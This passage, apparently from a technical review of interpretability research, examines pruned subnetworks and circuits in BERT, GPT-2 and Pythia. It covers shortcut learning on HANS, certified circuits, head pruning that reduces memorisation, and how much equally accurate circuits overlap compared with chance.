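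They compared ordinary cross-entropy with a debiasing objective called product of experts. This requires a second, very simple "bias model", which for MNLI sees only hand-made features of how many words the two sentences share. Training combines its probabilities $p_b$ with the subnetwork's probabilities $p_m$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big[\mathrm{softmax}(\log p_m+\log p_b)\big]_y$$

where $y$ is the right label. Suppose a sentence pair has complete word overlap and the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the subnetwork is undecided, the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When entailment is right, the loss pushes the subnetwork's score for it upwards with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. When neutral is right, it pushes the score for neutral upwards with a strength of 0.9. Ordinary cross-entropy would push with a strength of 0.67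 in both cases. The debiasing objective therefore gives much more influence to the rare examples that contradict the shortcut, but someone has to know what the shortcut is.

| Search | Weights retrained? | OOD data or knowledge of the bias? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on fine-tuned BERT, ordinary objective | No | Neither | Slightly better than full BERT on HANS and PAWS |
| Mask on fine-tuned BERT, debiasing objective | No | Knowledge of the bias | Better still on OOD data, slightly worse in-domain |
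| Mask, then fine-tuning of the subnetwork | Yes | Knowledge of the bias | Less biased than full BERT, even after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Mask on pretrained BERT, debiasing objective | No | Knowledge of the bias | Comparable to a debiased full BERT below 50% sparsity |
| Mask on fine-tuned BERT, OOD examples added | No | OOD training data | Nearly 100% on HANS at 20–70% sparsity |

Masks on the fine-tuned BERT kept at least 95% of its in-domain performance up to about 70% sparsity. At 90% sparsity they performed poorly, though raising the sparsity gradually from 70% helped. Some scores on PAWS rose at these high sparsities while performance on QQP collapsed. Liu and colleagues explain that even random guessing beats the biased full model on PAWS, so an out-of-distribution gain means little when in-domain performance has fallen sharply.

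The gains without OOD data are modest. Scores on HANS stayed below roughly 70%, on a test where guessing scores 50%. Meissner and colleagues' debiasing mask had an effect of similar size.

The near-perfect HANS scores need more caution because the training and test examples come from the same 30 templates, so a mask over 84 million weights could learn the templates themselves. At 50% sparsity, subnetworks given ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI after the search reached only about 90% on HANS, which suggests that training on biased data brought back part of the shortcut.

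Liu and colleagues conclude that a biased BERT contains subnetworks that already encode a less biased solution. Their results for pretrained BERT give reason to doubt this. Pretrained BERT has never seen MNLI labels, yet a mask can turn it into a model about as robust as a debiased, fine-tuned BERT. Mask training must therefore be able to learn much of the task, and it could do the same in a fine-tuned BERT.

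### Why the BERT results disagree

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork sparser than 30% that generalised as well as their full BERT, whereas Liu and colleagues found robust subnetworks at 70% sparsity. The gap is even larger when measured in weights, because Bhaskar and colleagues defined sparsity as the share of parts removed, and they removed only heads. At 30% sparsity, their masks remove about 47 heads, which hold about 11% of the weights.

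The objective explains much of this, since Bhaskar and colleagues' search did not reward avoiding the shortcut. When Liu and colleagues changed the objective but kept the same model and type of mask, OOD performance improved. The objective can also strongly affect masks over whole heads, as it did in Ahuja and colleagues' small transformer.

But Liu and colleagues also got slightly better OOD results than the full model with their ordinary objective, which uses no knowledge of the bias. This might be because the objective rewards correct labels instead of the model's own outputs, or because the finer masks can remove a few harmful weights from a head and keep the rest.

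The baselines also differ. Bhaskar and colleagues' full BERT got 86.7% of subject-object swaps right, while the best of McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERTs got 66%. Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks therefore had to match an unusually robust model on the kinds of sentence where it did best. Liu and colleagues tested on the whole of HANS, where their ordinary BERT did poorly, so there was more room for improvement.

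Repeating the 12-seed search over heads with a debiasing objective would be the direct way to separate these explanations. If the subnetworks then matched the full BERT on HANS, the objective would be the main cause. If they still fell short, the size of the masked units would be a more likely cause.

### Keeping only the parts that a search picks reliably

A search can also be steered without OOD data or a description of the bias. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that whether a part matters for a task should not depend on a few particular examples. The method deletes a random share of the examples, runs an existing search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part only if the search selects it in nearly all runs. The model's weights don't change.

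The method comes with a guarantee. If each example has a probability $p$ of deletion and a part must appear with a probability above $\tau$, then the decision about that part stays the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With their usual image settings, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, this gives $r=1$. A guarantee for 59 changes at the same $\tau$ requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run. The guarantee therefore covers small edits to the dataset but not a shift to a new kind of data, so evidence of any OOD benefit has to come from the experiments.

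For GPT-2 small, they applied the method to circuits from EAP-IG and tested them on prompts that differed from those used in the search:

| Task | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Edges kept, ordinary | Edges kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 49% |
| Harder version of IOI | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

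The harder version of IOI is the most informative, since the certified circuit scored 6 points higher than an ordinary circuit of the same size. But Anani and colleagues report the best accuracy over all circuit sizes, separately for each test set, so the OOD test data influenced the choice of size even though the search didn't use them.

The image results look more dramatic, but they don't show that a circuit can tell one class of image from another. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photos, the certified circuits scored 94% and a full image classifier scored 7%. However, each class has its own circuit, which was scored only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Ordinary circuits are a fairer comparison, because they were given the same easy test, and they scored 60%.

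### Using several subnetworks together

If nobody can tell which subnetwork is best, one option is to average the outputs of several. This helps when the subnetworks make different mistakes. Three subnetworks that are each right 80% of the time reach about 90% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 80% if they all fail on the same examples.

*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues, 2022) used pruning to create this variety. Several fine-tunings of one pretrained BERT tend to stay close to their common starting point, so averaging their predictions helps little. Kobayashi and colleagues removed a different 30% of the weights from each copy and fine-tuned the rest. The copies' predictions varied more, and on some tasks averaging them worked better than averaging the predictions of ordinary fine-tuned copies.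 The search used no OOD data, but the variety came partly from retraining the weights.

A newer method, from *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025), avoids running every copy separately. It prunes different heads from copies of one model and merges the copies into a single network, which keeps each copy's attention heads separate but averages their MLP weights. The copies can be fine-tuned or left frozen. The method mainly aims to improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It matched or surpassed ensembles of separately trained networks at estimating uncertainty, in close to the running time of one network.

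How the heads are chosen matters. One variant removes the heads that seem least important for accuracy, and Gabetni and colleagues generally recommend fine-tuning afterwards, because ordinary pruning can preserve accuracy while making confidence less reliable. The other variant uses noisy or otherwise difficult validation data to find the heads that matter for uncertainty, which is a form of steering with unfamiliar data.

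Averaging would probably not help BERT's subnetworks much at 70% sparsity, since nearly all of them follow the same shortcuts. It is more likely to help at 50% sparsity, where they fail on different kinds of sentence.

### Removing heads to reduce memorisation

Sometimes a mask changes a behaviour that the search did not target. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (October 2026) reported in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* that removing apparently redundant heads makes language models much less likely to repeat their training data word for word. They froze each model and learned a mask that removed as many heads as possible without making its predictions worse on a benchmark. They did this separately for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

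A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, produced the next 16, 32 or 50 exactly. The table gives results for 32 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model and benchmark | Heads removed | Benchmark score, before → after | Same number of random heads | Memorised passages, before → after | Same number of random heads |
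|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | Perplexity 10.1 → 9.2 | 146.8 | 5,540 → 473 | 330 |
| GPT-2 XL, LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | Accuracy 61.3% → 61.5% | 20.1% | 5,540 → 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | Perplexity 7.6 → 7.3 | 18.3 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-2.8B, LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | Accuracy 74.9% → 75.4% | 36.2% | 20,000 → 6,995 | 7,326 |
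| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | Perplexity 6.9 → 6.7 | 17.2 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 4,751 |
| Pythia-6.9B, LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | Accuracy 78.1% → 77.6% | 41.0% | 20,000 → 7,222 | 7,503 |

Memorisation fell by 44% to 94% across all passage lengths. The two benchmarks led to different sets of heads, and removing either set reduced memorisation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is spread over many heads.

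The random masks support that, since they cut memorisation about as much. What the learned masks add is the ability to do so without ruining the model's other predictions. (The random results for GPT-2 XL are identical for both benchmarks at every passage length, although the masks removed different numbers of heads, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Word-for-word recall may simply be fragile, because a single changed token ends it. If a pruned model had an independent 95% chance of producing the memorised token at each step, it would complete 19% of 32-token passages. But the masks affected memorised text more than other text. In GPT-2 XL, the average gap between the top two tokens' scores fell from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised passages, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on others.

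These results do not show that the pruned models generalise better. Each model was tested on new text from the benchmark used to choose its heads, but not on the other benchmark. Perplexity on WikiText could be lower because the mask suits Wikipedia articles.

### Choosing a subnetwork without OOD data

Suppose a search returns a dozen subnetworks with similar in-domain accuracy. In the ten-feature example, an in-domain test can't distinguish the robust classifier from the fragile one, because both get almost every in-domain example right.

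If the shortcut is known, one can look for familiar examples that contradict it. MNLI's training set has 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, or 128 after excluding those that a negation shortcut could handle. With 128 examples, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 4.4 points, small enough to detect differences like those between the BERT subnetworks on HANS. But BERT saw these pairs during fine-tuning and may have memorised their labels. At the same rate, the development set would contain only about seven such pairs, so a fair test would require setting aside some of the training pairs before fine-tuning.

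A September 2026 proposal tries to do without knowledge of the shortcut. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the circuits that an image classifier uses for the same class in different kinds of image, such as photos and cartoons. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and there are $c$ classes, their Circuit Alignment Score is

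$$\mathrm{CAS}=\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}$$

For example, suppose the dog circuits for photos and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.6, while the two dog–horse similarities are 0.3 and 0.4. The score is the difference between the two averages, 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. A high score means the classifier recognises a dog in much the same way in both domains, and differently from a horse.

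They calculated the score for 48 classifiers on the training domains and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy on a domain left out of training. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Benchmark | Circuit Alignment Score | Ordinary validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Office-Home | 0.82 | 0.68 |
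| DomainNet | 0.79 | 0.62 |

This is a clear improvement, though it may matter less in practice than the correlations suggest. With cartoons left out, the best classifier ranked in the top five by circuit score and in the top seven by validation accuracy. The score also needs several training domains, because its correlation with OOD accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 with only one.

The 48 classifiers were separate networks with different designs and training methods, not subnetworks of one model. The ranking also held within a single design, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95, but nobody has tested it on masks over the same weights.

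Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with perfect OOD accuracy must have stable, distinct circuits. Choosing a subnetwork requires the reverse, that stable circuits indicate good OOD accuracy, which they do not prove. They assume that circuit stability and OOD accuracy rise together, and support this with experiments.

That assumption could fail for BERT. MNLI contains several genres of text, which could serve as domains. But if the overlap shortcut works in all of them, a subnetwork that relies on it could use the same circuit for entailment in every genre. It would get a high score and still fail on HANS.

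## How little can two equally accurate subnetworks have in common?

Two subnetworks can do the same job without sharing a single part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the smallest case: a network with one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two nodes, A and B, that each copy it. The output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one node is 1, so the network simply returns $X$. Under zero ablation, its possible circuits behave as follows:

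| Nodes kept | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, A forced to 1 | $X=0$, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, node A alone and node B alone each match the full network. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out keeping both nodes but doesn't determine which one to keep. No other criterion that treats the two nodes alike could determine this either, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

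More tests help tell the circuits apart. When a researcher forces one node to 1, as in the last two columns, only the circuit with both nodes always matches the full network. But in a large network nobody knows in advance which parts to force, and two parts may be interchangeable on some inputs but not on others.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many of its circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own.

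Besides finding several circuits, Méloux and colleagues found several valid interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that matched the network's internal states perfectly, and several groups of neurons that matched a single algorithm. Even one neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if any output above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

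*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that these toy networks contain many incompatible circuits, even among the smallest ones, and Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations grows with the size of the network. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs to get only four answers right. A circuit in a language model has to work on hundreds or thousands of sentences, which should rule out many more candidates.

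### Twelve circuits in GPT-2

An overlap between two circuits means little without knowing how much to expect by chance. If two circuits contain $a$ and $b$ edges picked at random from $N$, they share $ab/N$ edges on average. When both have density $d$, that gives an intersection over union (IoU) of about

$$\frac{d}{2-d}$$

which is 1.3% for circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges, but 33% for subnetworks that keep half of their parts.

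Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times, changing only the seed, and found circuits that overlap far more than that. Each IOI circuit kept about 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 812. The 66 pairs of circuits generally had IoUs between 0.5 and 0.7, and results were similar for the greater-than task and a task about pronouns. Two IOI circuits share about 541 edges at an IoU of 0.5 and 669 at 0.7, compared with about 20 by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some parts may be vital and others redundant.

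### A search that avoids its earlier answers

Changing the seed shows how much circuits happen to differ, but not how much they could. Chen and colleagues therefore altered DiscoGP so that each new search tries to avoid edges that earlier searches chose. If $R$ is the set of edges already used, $|E|$ is the total number of edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is DiscoGP's probability of keeping edge $e$, the new penalty is

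$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The search adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_o$, to DiscoGP's usual loss. That loss already penalizes every edge with a weight $\lambda_s$, so if the two weights are equal, an edge in $R$ carries twice the penalty of an edge outside $R$. The search can still reuse an edge that is useful enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

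The two IOI sheaves with the least overlap contain 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each prefers the right name in every test sentence, with everything outside it set to zero. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that either contains, an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for other tasks, including grammatical choices such as "herself" rather than "himself" after "Margaret is describing":

| Task | Accuracy of the pair | IoU with penalty | IoU with new seed only | Edges shared by 20 runs with penalty |
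|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 11 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 37 |
| "himself" or "herself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 15 |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 10 |
| "these eye" or "these eyes" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 18 |

Some of these pairs are only roughly equal in accuracy. In Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, 20 penalised runs on IOI shared 39 edges, but the sheaves averaged only 79.6% accuracy.

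### Are 96 shared edges many or few?

Chen and colleagues describe an IoU of 4.1% as close to chance. Two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491, would share

$$\frac{1158\times 1289}{32491}\approx 46$$

edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. So the sheaves share twice as many edges as expected by chance, nearly eight standard deviations more, even though the search paid extra for every edge it reused.

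This pair is also the most extreme that they found. Neither sheaf is among the 40 IOI runs that the paper lists individually, so it isn't clear how many pairs there were to choose from. The first two penalised runs on that list are probably more typical, and they overlap much more:

| Two IOI circuits | Edges in each | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, new seed only | About 812 | 541–669 | 20 |
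| DiscoGP, new seed only | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 |
| DiscoGP with penalty, first two runs | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 |
| DiscoGP with penalty, least overlap | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 |

The chance figures are a little too low, because they treat every edge as equally likely. A working sheaf has to connect the input to the output, and its edges tend to cluster in certain layers. Random sheaves with both properties would share somewhat more than 46 edges, so these properties may explain part of the excess in the last row. The excess in the other rows is probably too large for them to explain.

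### Twenty sheaves and eleven edges

The 20 penalised IOI sheaves all share only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues conclude from this 0.15% overlap that the runs don't converge on a common core.

But that ratio can only fall as runs are added, since each new run can remove edges from the intersection and add edges to the union. Suppose 20 circuits each keep a random 90% of the same 1,000 edges. Any two have an IoU of about 0.82, but all 20 share only about 122 edges, which gives a ratio of about 12%.

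Chance is again the better comparison for the 11 shared edges. Twenty random sets of this size would share fewer than $10^{-26}$ edges on average, so 11 is far more than chance would produce. The random sets would together cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the sheaves did. The searches therefore draw on a limited pool of edges and pick the same few every time. The count reached 11 at the sixteenth run and stayed there for the remaining four, which looks more like convergence than Chen and colleagues suggest.

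When everything except those 11 edges is set to zero, the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one in over 90% of sentences, compared with an average of 99.6% for the complete sheaves. The other 900 or so edges in a typical sheaf add less than 10 percentage points, and nearly all the differences between sheaves are among those edges. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues say that the extra edges may be partly noise and that the shared ones could be essentially indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim.

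### The three-edge sheaf

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 edges for the smallest set that still works and found a chain of three. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output. On its own, this chain scores 86.7% on IOI.

The chain's wiring gives a good idea of how it works. The head's query and key inputs are both empty, so it averages over all tokens with equal weight. The first MLP layer processes each token separately, so the chain can hardly use word order, but it can use how often each name occurs. In IOI, the wrong name occurs twice and the right name once. A head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower the wrong one twice as much, leaving the right name with the higher score.

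Wang and colleagues had listed this head as a "negative name mover", one that lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the full model it mostly attends to the right name and so lowers the right answer's score. If this reading is correct, the three edges solve IOI in a way that the full model doesn't.

To test whether the chain is indispensable, Chen and colleagues removed its edges from the otherwise intact model:

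| Removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one of the three edges | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is essential. This is true of the full model but not within the chain, where cutting any edge leaves no path from input to output. However, the same table shows that GPT-2 fails at IOI after losing two particular edges out of 32,491. Those two edges still form a core, even though the model can lose either one and still do the task.

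The drop in accuracy from 99.8% after one removal to 31.6% after two is also puzzling. Once the edge from the head to the output is gone, cutting the edge into the head can affect the answer only through the layer-10 MLP and the final block. Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop, and the experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

Searches that had to avoid all three edges never found an IOI sheaf with more than 80% accuracy. They succeeded only when Chen and colleagues split IOI by the order of the names and searched each half separately. But within each half, the right name is always in the same position. It is the first name mentioned in one half, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", and the second in the other. A circuit that copies the first name would score 100% on one half and zero on the other, so success on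 the halves doesn't show that a circuit can do IOI without the core.

### Alternatives in use and alternatives in reserve

Models were already known to have spare components, such as GPT-2's backup heads. In the more general "hydra effect", later layers compensate for a missing head or layer. Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves are different because they are all active during normal operation, whereas backups become active only after damage.

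The experiments don't establish that the full model uses both sheaves. Running a sheaf means setting about 97% of the model's edges to zero, which is far more damage than removing a few heads. A part that contributes nothing in the full model, or even works against the right answer, could become useful then, as head 7 in layer 10 seems to. Showing that both sheaves are in use would require measuring what each contributes while the rest of the model is intact.

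The complement test also suggests that neither sheaf can readily replace the other. Removing the sheaf with 1,158 edges leaves 93% of the other sheaf's edges in place, but the remaining model picks the right name only 46.2% of the time. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the roughly 30,000 edges outside both sheaves interfere.

In the Edge Pruning paper, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each of a circuit's edges from the circuit and, separately, from the full model, and compared the effects. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost linearly related. Removing some other edges had no effect on the model but a small one on the circuit, perhaps because the circuit had lost their backups. The same comparison on the low-overlap sheaves would show how many of their edges the full model relies on.

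### Why a stricter objective leaves less room

Other search methods also return varying circuits. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tests heads within a layer. Under interchange ablation, the resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges and had 174 in common. Under zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges and had 302 in common. EAP's circuits changed when the names in the sentences changed, although they did poorly on IOI anyway.

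The most informative comparison is between two objectives for Edge Pruning:

| Task | Objective | Lowest IoU of any pair | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| IOI | Cross-entropy | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |
| Docstring | Cross-entropy | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |

Cross-entropy rewards only the correct name, whereas a circuit trained with KL divergence also needs the edges that contribute to the probabilities of alternatives such as "them". Fewer sets of edges meet this requirement, so circuits from different runs can differ less. The larger size of the KL circuits explains little of the difference in overlap, since it raises the IoU expected by chance only from about 0.5% to 0.8%.

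The overlap under KL divergence is more relevant for explaining the model than the overlap under cross-entropy. Many small sets of edges can pick the right one of two names, but that is a much weaker requirement than reproducing what GPT-2 does with the sentence. Chen and colleagues say that KL divergence makes the search look more stable than it is, but one could equally say that cross-entropy exaggerates the model's redundancy.

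Even the lowest IoU in the cross-entropy results, 0.064, is well above chance. Two circuits of 320 edges each with that IoU share about 38 edges, when 3 would be expected by chance. Their IoU is higher than that of the two sheaves with 96 edges in common, and their overlap relative to chance is six times as large.

### The counting argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should exist. It relies on the fact that a large collection of numbers has many subsets with nearly the same sum. In the earlier example of five random routes, two different choices both added up to 0.48. The argument has four steps.

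1. Treat each edge's effect on the outputs as a fixed list of $D$ numbers, one for each output on each test sentence. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' lists.
2. Divide the space of possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If no edge moves any output by more than $B$, circuits with $s$ edges can fall into at most $K=(\lceil 2sB/\delta\rceil+1)^D$ cells. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of the $E$ edges. If that number exceeds $K$, two of them must land in the same cell, so their outputs differ by at most $\delta$.
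3. If the model's top answer leads by more than twice the change in any output, the answer stays the same.
4. If the average cell contains more circuits than could all overlap heavily with any one of them, some cell contains two circuits with a low IoU.

The strength of this argument depends on $D$. For circuits of 928 edges, the average size of the penalised IOI sheaves, chosen from 32,491 edges, two circuits must fall in the same cell if $D$ is below about 700. This assumes that no edge moves an output by more than 0.1 and that $\delta$ is 0.5. The limit is high enough to include the difference between the two names' scores on about 700 sentences, but too low to include the scores for the full vocabulary on even one sentence. The experiments show the same dependence on $D$, with circuits overlapping more when they have more outputs to match.

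The proof also counts a part's whole output as one edge, so GPT-2 small has only 156 edges. With the same $B$ and $\delta$, the guarantee then holds only up to about 30 output numbers, and the low-overlap condition in step 4 is even stricter.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It adds up fixed effects, although removing one edge changes what later parts do with the others, and it leaves out the rescaling at each layer. More importantly, two circuits in the same cell agree with each other but could both be wrong, because the theorem assumes that they agree with the full model. The argument makes it unsurprising that a large model has many circuits for a narrow task, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 has two faithful circuits with little in common.

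### Separate groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz found small sets of neurons that had none in common, though in a different kind of experiment. Questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" require two steps, identifying Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with the ones they took when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

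| Model | Questions tested | All 12 neurons flip the answer | Two separate subsets each flip it | 12 random neurons flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Separate subsets were more common when the right answer had a small lead. Among the questions where all 12 neurons flipped the answer, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a lead of less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact counts are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

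This pattern would arise if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 1.5, any two neurons flip the answer, so there are six separate pairs. If the lead is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven share at least two. In Yavuz's data, the effects roughly add up, although a group's effect is somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. So finding two separate subsets may be better evidence that the answer was close than that the model has several mechanisms.

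These neurons also change an answer rather than produce one. Some of their effect is disruption, because values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the lead almost enough to flip the answer. For the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, the four subsets that Yavuz checked by letting the model write its answer all shared two neurons.

### Why BERT's subnetworks share more

The 12 subnetworks of BERT at 70% sparsity have nine heads in common, about a quarter of the heads in each. The 20 IOI sheaves have about 1% of their edges in common. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies set up their searches.

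The size of the units matters most. A BERT subnetwork at 70% sparsity keeps about 35 of 144 heads, so two random ones would have an IoU of 14%. At 50% sparsity, two random ones would have an IoU of 30%, which is higher than for any of the DiscoGP pairs found with different seeds. Two circuits can also use the same heads but connect them differently. Chen and colleagues report a node IoU of 64.2% for the two IOI sheaves with an edge IoU of 4.1%, but chance alone would give a node IoU of 54% because each sheaf uses about 70% of the nodes.

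Depending on the choice of unit, circuits for different tasks can look more alike than two circuits for the same task. In Gemma-2 models, Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP layers for any two of six tasks had an IoU between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. With neurons as the units, the IoU was at most 0.19 in every model they tested, except between two closely related sets of exam questions.

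The objectives also differ, with KL divergence for BERT's search and cross-entropy for DiscoGP, but this probably matters less here than it did for Edge Pruning, because MNLI has only three labels to match. The variety of the data may matter more. MNLI's sentence pairs come from many kinds of text, while the IOI sentences come from 15 templates. A subnetwork has fewer ways to handle varied sentences than to choose between two names in a familiar pattern. BERT's search also had no penalty for reusing heads.

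BERT's subnetworks have nine parts in common and GPT-2's have 11, while random masks would share far less than one in either case. This overlap doesn't show how many of BERT's nine shared heads a subnetwork could do without. Running the same search with an overlap penalty would test this, and some of the nine would probably drop out. Removing the three early heads that matter most on HANS lowers the full model's MNLI accuracy by only 2.9 points, just inside the 3-point tolerance, so a search that penalized those heads would gain little by keeping them.

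## When do different parts mean a different computation?

Two subnetworks with few parts in common may still work in the same way, so their overlap can't settle whether a model has two methods for a task. It is easy to confuse three separate claims about such a pair, and each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| They contain different parts | Compare the masks, and compare their overlap with chance and with reruns of the same search | Overlap depends on the size of the units and of the subnetworks |
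| They give different outputs on some inputs | Run both on the same inputs under the same ablation, including inputs that neither search used | One subnetwork may just be a worse copy of the model |
| They compute their answers differently | Change something inside both that should affect one method but not the other | The change may come so late in the network that the answer is already there |

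In the earlier toy case, a subnetwork that keeps edge A and one that keeps the redundant edge B have different parts but perform the same computation. Two subnetworks can also follow the same steps but give different outputs if they are slightly biased towards different labels.

Two networks can also give the same outputs but work differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first, while others look for duplicates by counting. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, construct an extreme case, a recurrent network and a simple chain whose outputs depend on the input in the same way after two steps. Setting the input and reading that output can't tell the two apart, however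 many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### Circuits for rare and common words

The June 2026 Pythia study by Makou and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to test all three claims on the same circuits. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again, after which the model must copy the sixth.

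Makou and colleagues made four groups of 703 words, matched for word length, that ranged from rare to very common in Pythia's training data. A fifth, mixed condition drew words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each condition in each of five models, which gave the 75 circuits. The universal core is the set of edges common to all five conditions. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of this core by itself as a share of a complete circuit's accuracy.

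| Model | IoU, same word group | IoU, different groups | Accuracy on own group | Accuracy on other groups | Core alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

The circuits look specialised when compared by their edges. In every model, circuits from the same word group overlap more than circuits from different groups, by more than chance would explain. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also bigger. In the largest model, they keep 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for very common words.

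But each circuit does nearly as well on other groups' words as on those of its own group. The circuits differ in structure as if each served one kind of input, but tests of what they do don't reliably show this specialization. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

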